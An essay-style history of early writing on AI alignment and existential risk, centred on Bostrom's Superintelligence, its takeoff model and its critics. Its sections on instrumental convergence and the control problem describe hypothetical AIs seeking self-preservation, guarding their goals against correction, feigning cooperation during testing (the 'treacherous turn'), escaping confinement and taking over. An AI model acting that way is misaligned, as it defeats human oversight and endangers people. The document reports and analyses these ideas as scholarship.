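# Early Public Writing on AI Alignment and Existential Risk, 2014–2018

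## Writing about AI risk before 2014, and the terms it used

Between 2014 and 2018, the idea that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control spread from a few research groups to a mass audience. It spread through books, blog posts, open letters, newspaper warnings and technical papers. The best known of these is *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford. The idea was already about fifty years old by 2014. A handful of writers had worked out most of its parts, but few people had read them, and most AI researchers who knew of the idea thought it far-fetched.

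### The basic terms

The AI programs that made news in the 2010s were narrow, meaning each did one kind of task. In the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gave the examples of AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players but could not play chess, and Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! but could not drive a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person can. Leike preferred the term "human-level AI" and defined it slightly more strictly, as AI that can do everything humans can do. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so superhuman chess play alone does not qualify.

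An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. A car theft harms one person, who can recover, a genocide destroys a people, and the thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can recover from it. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom's definition includes a future in which people survive but can never again develop. According to IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge used the term more narrowly, for threats to the existence of the whole species. Two writers who warn of "existential" risk can therefore mean different outcomes.

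Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Writers in 2014 and 2015 often used the terms "value alignment" or "friendly AI". An aligned system can still serve bad intentions, and Pueyo (2018) objected to the whole literature on that ground in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. He argued that it treated the danger as a technical problem, when a superintelligence perfectly aligned with the growth of firms could still ruin most people and much of the biosphere.

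### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing. In a short chapter, Good (1962) imagined engineers building increasingly intelligent machines. If they could build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby by spending many times as much, and a baby Newton by spending a few per cent more. They could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one.

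Three years later, Good (1965) presented this as an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument relies mostly on the definition, which compares the machine with individual people. A machine could outdo any single engineer without outdoing the whole profession, and the argument doesn't establish how much better each generation would be than the last or how long it would take to build.

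I. J. Good was hopeful about ultraintelligent machines. He opened his 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", by saying that human survival depended on building one early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before 2000. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

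Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, thought Good had not followed his idea through to its disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity" and listed human extinction among its possible results. He also gave two reasons not to count on controlling such a machine. First, he compared confining it to locking a person in a house, with masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely think of helpful advice for the masters that also led to escape. Second, Vinge argued that built-in rules, like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, would make a machine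 less able if they were strict enough to be safe, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous models.

The second argument depends on a guess about what buyers and governments would choose. Vinge's date for the Singularity depended on a trend in computer hardware. He conceded that if single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, the machines of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and the Singularity might never come.

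The first of these warnings to reach a large general readership came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long article in *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day, which he thought would be enough for an intelligent robot, and he thought self-replicating robots would be only a small step further. He worried as much that small groups would use the new knowledge to kill on purpose. He proposed "relinquishment", a decision not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge, modeled on the American decision to give up biological weapons. Joy wrote little about machines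 that faithfully pursue badly chosen goals, which became the central concern of the later literature. That July, Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that the article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that CNN had interviewed Joy.

Bostrom, the philosopher who would later do most to publicise the risk from AI, gave badly programmed superintelligence a single paragraph in his 2002 paper. He wrote that people might give the first superintelligence a mistaken goal and that it might have the power to carry it out. If told to solve a mathematical problem, it could turn the solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked. Bostrom ranked the sudden routes to extinction roughly by probability, though only as a basis for discussion. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war,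 and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might all be living.

### A small readership and a sceptical profession

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the subject's first full-time organisation, the Singularity Institute, in 2000. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, his early excitement about AI turned to terror. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues stated the institute's aim as lowering the risk of a catastrophe from Good's intelligence explosion. For years the institute spent much of its effort gathering supporters. By the time of its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), it had published more than thirty research papers, and its leaders judged the community large enough to "pivot to research". It had also sold its annual conference to Singularity University,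 a separate body, and it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to end the confusion between the two names (MIRI, 2013).

Much of that community had formed on LessWrong, a group blog that started in February 2009 with Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. According to the site's *History of Less Wrong*, he had turned to teaching rationality because he was making too little progress on AI safety by himself and wanted to train people who could help. Traffic peaked at a little over 15,000 page views a day.

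The site's census, *2012 Survey Results* (2012), drew 1,195 responses, about half of them from people who read the site but never posted. The organiser suspected that the survey had missed many people close to the community, so the total is better read as a minimum. Only 39 respondents worked in AI. The site was the main popular forum for the subject, but only 13.5 per cent of respondents chose "unfriendly AI" as the disaster most likely to kill more than nine-tenths of humanity before 2100, against 23 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 14.5 per cent for environmental collapse.

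Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about the human future. Its money came from a gift of more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, made to the university. According to Ough, the institute's share paid for a few people for three years. Its researchers began with the ethics of human enhancement and moved towards AI only in the early 2010s, as machine learning improved.

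The AI profession had examined these risks once, through a panel on the field's long-term future. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft convened it in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and it met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group working on these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely.

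The panellists did not explain their verdict. The interim report's nearest thing to an argument is a comparison with 1975, when molecular biologists met at the same place to discuss a technique that was advancing very fast. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful" progress, and its practitioners found the pace a little disappointing. The panellists did see value in research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". They also discussed how criminals and hostile governments might use AI.

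The warnings met resistance partly because of who was making them. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist. Leike wrote more bluntly in his thesis that for decades serious researchers avoided talk of human-level AI, and "crackpots" filled the gap. Leike was not a neutral observer, since MIRI had helped him run workshops, but his account agrees with Selman's on this point. Of the writers described so far, Good was closest to the field, having assessed an early neural network for IBM in 1960. The others were a novelist, a computer architect, a philosopher and an autodidact. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, found that few AI specialists took part in the later debates that shaped public perception and government policy, while prominent people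 from other fields did.

The last notable book before Bostrom's was *Our Final Invention* (2013), by the documentary film-maker James Barrat. He went to Virginia to ask Good's friends about him for a chapter that a science fiction website ran as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good's former assistant gave him a note that Good had written in 1998 for an award ceremony, but that nobody had read aloud. In it Good took back the hopeful opening of his 1965 paper. He now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. Brundage (2015), reviewing *Superintelligence* for an academic journal, classed Barrat's book as journalism and found Bostrom's clearer and more rigorous than anything before it.

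### What changed by 2014

In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the main contest in image recognition by a wide margin, and companies began hiring the small number of people who knew how to build such systems. The method, deep learning, trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Its core ideas dated from the 1980s, but according to Selman it had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He said few researchers had seen the advance coming, since many had given up on neural networks. In his view, "a good fraction" of AI researchers changed their minds within five years of the panel mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Older techniques for planning and reasoning had relied on other systems to supply perception, and such systems now existed. The other reason he stressed was commercial interest from Google, Facebook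 and Baidu on a scale new to the field.

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a young London company whose motto was to "solve intelligence". DeepMind had written a single program that learned to play different Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. Leike records that by 2015 the program reached at least three-quarters of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. This was far from AGI, but it was now clear that serious researchers were trying to build it.

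New institutes appeared in the same years. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began at Cambridge in 2012 to study threats to human survival, including AI. In 2014 the physicist Max Tegmark and several others started the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. It published an open letter on AI research in January 2015. Bostrom's institute was already at work in Oxford, so when *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, reporters could interview academics who studied the subject.

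### Four kinds of evidence for influence

AI and the writing about it advanced together, so it is hard to tell which of them changed a particular person's mind. Four kinds of evidence bear on the question, and some are much stronger than others.

Figures on reach, such as copies sold, page views and television appearances, are the easiest to find. They indicate how many people could have encountered an argument, but not how many understood or believed it, and they often count the same people repeatedly. Half of the LessWrong users who answered a question in 2012 about their time on the site reported spending at least ten minutes a day there, so 15,000 daily page views meant far fewer than 15,000 readers.

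Testimony is what people report about their own influences, as Joy did in his article. He traced his unease to a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, and then to particular books and passages that he went on to read. Such an account can show what someone read and what he took from it, but not what he would have thought otherwise. Readers who were unpersuaded by the same books also seldom write about it.

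A citation in a document such as a parliamentary report or a company's charter shows that the drafters knew of a text or an argument, but not that they agreed with it. For example, Horvitz and Selman mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, and a forthcoming film of it, as signs of growing public concern in a report that rejected the idea of a coming singularity. Evidence of effect has to come from the money, rule or research programme that followed.

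The closest thing to proof that a text influenced people is a measured change in their opinions. Researchers can give a text to some people and withhold it from others, at random, to show whether it changed its readers' views, though the result covers only the period they measure. Repeated polls can show that opinion changed, but not why. Selman's "change in sentiment" among AI researchers is weaker evidence than either, because it is one participant's impression, with no count of opinions before or after. He attributed the change to technical and commercial causes and did not mention a book.

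## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014)

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* grew out of a broad survey of existential risks that Bostrom was working on in 2009, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile by Khatchadourian (2015). The chapter on AI outgrew the others, so he moved it into a separate file, which became the book. Most of the ideas had already been published by Good, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, and in Bostrom's own papers. Khatchadourian thought Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic life.

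The book begins with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to advise and protect them. Finding an owl egg looks so hard that they put off learning how to tame owls until they have one. Bostrom thought people were treating AI in much the same way. He also wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he did not know which ones.

Bostrom often described possibilities without saying what he concluded from them. One critic, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, found the conclusions so often implicit that the review had to begin by reconstructing the main argument as a list of premises. In outline, Bostrom argued that machines can become superintelligent, and that this could happen fast enough to leave one machine in control of the world. That machine could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it reason to displace humanity.

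### Paths to superintelligence and the speed of takeoff

Bostrom considered five routes to superintelligence. Programmers could build an AI. Engineers could scan a human brain and run a copy of it as software, which he called whole brain emulation. Doctors could raise human intelligence with drugs or by selecting embryos. Surgeons could connect brains to computers. Better networks and institutions could make whole groups of people more capable. He thought AI was the most plausible route. He also expected machines to eventually far surpass human intelligence because, as Brundage (2015) noted in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, people can copy software, edit it and give it more memory and processing power.

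Bostrom was careful about dates, giving human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, based partly on a survey of researchers that he had helped to run. He was bolder about what would come next. Following Yudkowsky, he put a village idiot and Einstein close together on the scale of intelligence, rather than at opposite ends as people tend to, and put superintelligence much further along. He told Khatchadourian that the two brains are almost identical. Researchers might therefore work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot, and see nothing alarming until they were one step from radical superintelligence.

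How long that step takes matters a great deal for what anyone could do about it. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, summarised Bostrom's three cases. As Grace (2014) explained in *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A slow takeoff would leave time for laws and treaties. In a fast one, people might not notice before it was over. Bostrom could not exclude a slow takeoff but thought the other two likelier, and he reasoned about them with a formula:

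rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Optimisation power (O) is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, whether by its programmers or by the system itself. Recalcitrance (R) is how hard the system is to improve. As Grace pointed out, the formula is true by definition, so it predicts nothing without assumptions about how O and R will behave.

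If a fixed team does all the work and recalcitrance stays the same, O/R is constant and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Now suppose that the system does the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, so that O = kI for some constant k. If R is still constant, then dI/dt = (k/R)I, which has the solution I(t) = I₀e^(kt/R), where I₀ is the starting level. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, with a doubling time of (R ln 2)/k. If k/R is 1 per year, it doubles about every eight months. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point where the system's own efforts become the main source of its further improvement.

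In the table below, a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and supplies all its own optimisation power (O = I). Only recalcitrance varies between rows.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | Formula | Intelligence after t years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the square of intelligence (R = I²) | dI/dt = 1/I | √(1 + 2t) | 2.6 |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence (R = I) | dI/dt = 1 | 1 + t | 4 |
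| Stays constant (R = 1) | dI/dt = I | e^t | 20 |
| Falls in inverse proportion (R = 1/I) | dI/dt = I² | 1/(1 − t) | infinite after one year |

In the top row, the system does all its own research, but its progress still slows because each gain makes the next one harder. In the bottom row, the first doubling takes six months, the next three months, and the next six weeks, and the curve becomes vertical at the end of the first year. No physical machine could follow that curve all the way, but a machine could become very capable before it reached a limit. The numbers also depend on a unit of intelligence that nobody has. On a scale that counted doublings, for example, the exponential row would be a straight line.

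Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance for AI. Researchers might lack only one key insight. A project could buy more hardware, and a machine that read at computer speed could absorb the whole internet. He expected optimisation power to rise as well, first because a human-level system would attract money and talent, and then because the system would help improve itself.

Grace did not think the argument held. She mainly doubted what it said about the period before crossover, since very few projects supply most of their own inputs. She imagined Google making its search engine ten per cent faster. If its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. She also looked for evidence that more money speeds up research, and tested this on renewable energy because she thought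 its funding had probably been unstable. Funding had risen steeply in the early 1980s, after the 1979 oil crisis, but she found surprisingly little relationship between it and progress. This was only one technology, but Bostrom had offered no figures for how far optimisation power would rise or where crossover lay.

The mathematics is still unsettled. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to get than recent economic models suggested. Growth can also outpace any exponential while remaining finite at all times. Whether growth becomes infinite depends largely on the "generation time", the time it takes to complete one round of AI improving AI. If every round takes at least a month, for example, a system gets at most twelve rounds a year, so finite improvements in each round can't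 add up to infinite growth in that time.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff speed matters to the rest of the argument because it affects how many powerful projects the world ends up with. Bostrom asked whether the leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take over the world. A project with that advantage could form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

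On the same curves, a project with a modest head start could come to dominate if recalcitrance falls, but probably could not if it rises. Suppose two projects share no knowledge. If both grow exponentially at the rate in the table, one that starts a year ahead stays 2.7 times as intelligent as its rival. If both grow linearly, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. In the bottom row, a rival six months behind has only doubled its intelligence by the time the leader's curve goes vertical.

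The economist Robin Hanson rejected this picture, and Brundage gave Hanson's objection a prominent place in his review. Hanson regarded "intelligence" as a name for being good at many mental tasks, using many separate modules. He therefore saw no single place to improve it, and no plausible way for one project to outpace all the world's other innovators combined. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated this at length on their shared blog in 2008. Bostrom's best answer is that a project that found the missing insight would have something its rivals lacked, but this works only if general intelligence depends on such an insight, which was the point in dispute.

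Others doubted that intelligence converts so readily into power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis accused Bostrom of assuming that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom had never claimed that intelligence could be infinite or make a machine omnipotent. It argued that intelligence and accumulated knowledge give people a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, even though human power has limits, and that an AI would need only a similar advantage over people. The comparison is a good reply to the charge that Bostrom treated intelligence as unlimited power, but it is weaker support for a sudden takeover by one machine. People accumulated their knowledge in large groups over thousands of years, which is closer to Hanson's view of how progress works.

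### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom used the orthogonality thesis to answer the hope that great intelligence would make a powerful machine wise and kind, and therefore no threat. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had held that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi, or making paperclips. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), called the thesis central to the book and found little difference between the book's arguments for it and the paper's.

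By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and feel moved to act on them. The philosopher David Hume had held that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, which would answer the objection. Bostrom did not want to rely on Hume, so he borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. A machine could likewise plan very well while lacking whatever it takes to appreciate moral facts.

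The reply succeeds because the thesis concerns only which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. To argue that AI is dangerous, Bostrom needed a further claim. He argued in the same paper that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would probably be easier to build than one with human values.

The instrumental convergence thesis covers the means such a machine would use. Whatever an agent's final goal, some things nearly always help. Bostrom discussed five:

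- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping its present goals, because a future self with other goals would work for those.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better thinking leads to better decisions.
- Better technology, which turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resources, which nearly every project can use.

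He qualified each of these. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise that others can trust, and one with good advisers might not need to become more intelligent itself. He admitted that the reasoning is most straightforward for a singleton with no rivals and gets complicated when several superintelligences compete. This part of the argument therefore depends a good deal on the earlier one about decisive advantage.

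Modest goals offer less protection than one might expect. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then check its count repeatedly, acquiring more resources to improve each check. Each check is less useful than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop unless it has something better to do or checking has a drawback. People are at risk because they could interfere with the agent's plans and because they are made of matter it could use.

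### Failure modes and the control problem

Bostrom then considered how a well-intentioned project could still end in disaster. In "perverse instantiation", the machine satisfies the wording of its goal in a way that its makers would hate. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave an example that Brundage quoted: an AI told to keep people safe and happy might put everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. The paperclip story illustrates a related failure, "infrastructure profusion". An AI that runs a factory with the goal of maximising paperclip output converts the Earth, and then everything else within reach, into paperclips and the means of making them. This failure happens because the AI has no reason to stop, rather than because of a loophole in the wording of its goal.

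Bostrom argued that testing an AI for safety could mislead, because an AI too weak to get its way would have good reason to cooperate until it was strong enough. He called this change of behaviour the "treacherous turn". It is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a machine's record of good behaviour. It also makes the theory hard to check from outside, since safe and dangerous machines could both behave well while they are weak.

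The control problem is how people can keep a superintelligence from acting against their interests. Bostrom divided the possible solutions into two groups. The first, capability control, limits what the machine can do. Its makers might cut it off from the internet, restrict its hardware or its information, install tripwires that shut it down, or arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. Bostrom considered capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure", because a superintelligence would look for ways around it.

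Motivation selection is an attempt to choose what the machine wants. Programmers might write down rules or goals, or limit its ambitions to a small task. They might start with a mind that already has decent motives, such as an emulated human brain, and enhance it. Or they could have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and pursue that. Bostrom leaned towards the last approach because programmers would not have to settle ethics first.

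He also compared three types of system. An "oracle" only answers questions, a "genie" carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a "sovereign" acts on its own in pursuit of long-range aims. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that even an oracle, which sounds like the safest of the three, might contain goal-seeking processes. For example, if someone asked it whether a DeLorean could travel back to 1955, it might find one to experiment on.

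Even a programmer who knew which values to choose would face what Bostrom called the value-loading problem. Typing "happiness" into a program is not enough, because the definition has to end in operations that a computer can perform. Bostrom examined several methods, including rewarding the machine for good behaviour, and thought the most promising was to have it treat human values as unknown and learn them from evidence. Programmers would have to finish this work before the machine became powerful enough to resist correction. Brundage thought Bostrom had shown convincingly why naïve approaches would fail, but found none of the better ones detailed enough to implement soon.

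### Reviews and replies

Brundage's main complaint concerned the closing chapters on strategy, where Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and says that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. Brundage found this hard to disagree with but not very useful, since Bostrom did not say which technologies to slow or how competing companies might come to cooperate. Two years after the book came out, Thornhill (2016) reported in *Artificial intelligence* that Bostrom had told the *Financial Times* that regulation would be premature and that research on predicting and controlling advanced systems was needed instead.

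Edward Moore Geist, a historian and nuclear security fellow at Stanford, wrote the harshest of the notable reviews, *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*, for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Geist (2015) argued that AI researchers had already tried Bostrom's route and found that it did not work. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote the General Problem Solver, which could in principle solve any fully specified problem, but most real problems are not fully specified, and the program was bad at those. Researchers concluded that a program's power came far more from its knowledge than from its method of reasoning. In the 1980s they proved that answering even simple questions from a store of knowledge can take exponentially long in the worst case. A machine would therefore need more and more time to use its knowledge as that knowledge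 grew. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, similarly suggested that AI might one day hit a "wall" of complexity.

In terms of Bostrom's formula, Geist and Bengio were predicting that recalcitrance would rise steeply. That is a good reason to doubt the lower rows of the table and the sudden takeover that depends on them, but it does not show that AI could not surpass humans. The worst-case proofs apply to human brains too, and people manage with shortcuts that usually work, as a machine could. Geist himself accepted that these obstacles would not prevent human-level AI.

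His other technical objection drew on Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote to invent new concepts and new rules for inventing them. Lenat entered it in the 1981 national tournament of a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. It won with a fleet that experienced players had laughed at, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But Eurisko needed supervision because its changes to itself could damage its control structure, and Lenat eventually had to limit those changes. Geist concluded that a machine cannot keep inventing new concepts without risking a change in what its goals mean, so its goals would probably mutate.

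Bostrom had already given his answer in his 2012 paper, where he argued that an agent has strong reason to protect its final goals. I think Geist has the stronger argument if the question is whether a machine *could* protect them, since a machine may have a reason to protect its goals without being able to.

But Geist expected the mutated goals to resemble the drives to survive and reproduce, and a powerful machine with those drives would hardly be safer. His objection therefore weakens Bostrom's remedy without removing the danger.

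The AI researchers in Khatchadourian's profile objected mostly to the timing. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford said AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, said nobody responsible expected anything like it within five to ten years, though most computer scientists would grant that it could happen in a million years. Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning, did not expect it before 2070. He did not find the prospect reassuring, because he saw no good record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

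Stuart Russell, a leading AI textbook author who supported Bostrom, answered with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows only that eminent experts can be wrong, and Khatchadourian noted that the history of science also has plenty of unfulfilled promises. Khatchadourian gave a more telling example from AI. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that describing the content of an image would take at least twenty more years of basic research, but a month later Google announced a system that captioned photographs.

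Bostrom himself replied that his critics fell into two camps. Some thought the control problem was easy or imaginary and others thought it was hopeless, so neither camp saw a reason to work on it. He believed the problem might be hard but solvable with an early start. He told Thornhill that the work made sense whether the risk was "1 per cent, 80 per cent, or anywhere in between". This argument is persuasive for a small research programme, which costs little. It would not apply to a costly measure such as halting AI development, where the difference between 1 and 80 per cent would matter a great deal.

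### Reach

*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* best-seller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, the University of Oxford's case study for the UK's 2021 research assessment, reports sales of over 250,000 copies and translations into 31 languages. By October 2020, Bostrom's March 2015 TED talk had over 4.8 million views on TED's site and over 2.2 million on YouTube.

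The university also says the book reached over seven million people. That figure seems to come from views of a short talk rather than readers of the book, since the two view counts add up to seven million.

The university wrote this account to demonstrate its own influence, for an exercise in which good marks bring public money. Its evidence that the book changed minds consists of public statements by dozens of people who said Bostrom had altered their view of AI risk, including one who wanted to change fields and work on the control problem, and a novelist who traced her interest in the subject to him. The university chose these statements itself and offers no measure of anyone's opinion before and after reading. It also makes claims about funders and parliamentary committees, which have to be checked against those bodies' records.

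### The book after language models

Bostrom wrote three years before researchers published the design behind ChatGPT and other large language models, which learn by predicting text. He imagined a machine that reached human level and then gained a great deal by reading the internet. A commenter on Grace's 2014 summary asked why such a machine would not have read most of the internet on the way there. Language models support the commenter's point, because their makers trained them on internet text early, and those easy gains can no longer cause a sudden jump at human level.

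The value-loading problem has changed too. Language models use the word "happiness" sensibly without anyone having defined it in code, and they usually grasp what a person means by a loosely worded request, so the literal-minded genie is a poor guide to how they fail. Bostrom also expected a single-minded pi calculator to be easier to build than a machine with human-like habits of thought, and that has not proved true. But his concern went beyond misunderstanding. In the book, a superintelligence might know that its makers meant something else and still pursue the goal it had. There is much more evidence that language models understand human values than that they are motivated by them.

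Other parts of the book have held up better. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On*, a sceptical retrospective, describes ChatGPT as an oracle. It uses "genies" for the custom versions OpenAI released a year later, which could take actions. Companies moved past the oracle, the more cautious design, almost at once. They also increasingly use AI in AI research, so the feedback loop in Bostrom's formula now exists, whatever its strength. But so far the advance has taken years and several companies have stayed close together. This is closer to what Hanson expected than to a takeover by one project.

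The *Quillette* essay also objects that computer code contains nothing like desire, and that a machine without feelings could not truly value anything. This misses Bostrom's argument, which requires only that a system plan effectively towards some outcome. AI agents already do that for hours at a time, though whether they feel anything is unsettled.

The closest thing to a successor is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They keep the core of orthogonality and instrumental convergence, though they mostly don't use those terms. They argue that a superintelligence would have strange goals, would want resources, and would defeat anyone in its way. They drop Bostrom's survey of paths to superintelligence and his takeoff formula, and their case does not depend on an intelligence explosion that lasts days.

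The largest change is in how the machine gets its goals. Bostrom worried that programmers would specify the wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers no longer specify goals at all, because they grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can read, and get whatever drives emerge. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for reproduction but produced creatures who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. The new version fits much better with the fact that language models understand what people mean. But it relies heavily on the comparison with evolution, which involved no training on a library of human writing and no correction for misbehavior.

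Yudkowsky and Soares are also far more certain than Bostrom was. They want an international ban on building superintelligence, whereas he wanted research and thought regulation premature. In *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they collect warnings from American politicians and contend that the main obstacle is getting people to understand the danger. But many of Bostrom's critics in 2014 and 2015 understood his argument well enough and disputed its premises.

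## The press warnings by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates

Between May 2014 and January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates publicly warned about advanced AI. None of them did AI research, but all three were far more famous than Bostrom, and most of what they said was short enough for reporters to quote in full. Musk spoke about the subject again in July 2017, to an audience of US state governors.

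### Five warnings in nine months

The earliest warning appeared in the British newspaper *The Independent* on 1 May 2014, under a headline about whether people were taking AI seriously enough. Hawking wrote it with Stuart Russell, the AI textbook author, and two physicists, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They began by discussing *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film then in cinemas, and argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

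The four scientists expected great benefits, perhaps including an end to war, disease and poverty. They warned that armed forces were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and that AI might disrupt the economy in the medium term. Looking further ahead, they knew of no physical law that would stop matter from computing better than a human brain does, and they cited Good's argument that superhuman machines could keep improving their own design. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, the scientists argued, people would surely do more than promise to leave the lights on, but that was roughly how the world was treating AI.

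They wanted more research, and named four non-profit institutes that were doing it. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark sat on the advisory board of one of these, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as the University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned when it announced the article. Hawking was also a founding member of the scientific advisory board of another, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, according to the institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*.

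The newspaper named only Hawking in the title and the photo caption, although a line underneath credited "a group of leading scientists". Russell, the one AI researcher among them, was named in the biographical note at the end. The article mentions Apple's voice assistant Siri once, in a list of recent products, but the technology site TechRadar titled its coverage *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*.

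Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter on 3 August 2014. He wrote that people needed to be "super careful with AI", which was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second post he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but called this "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

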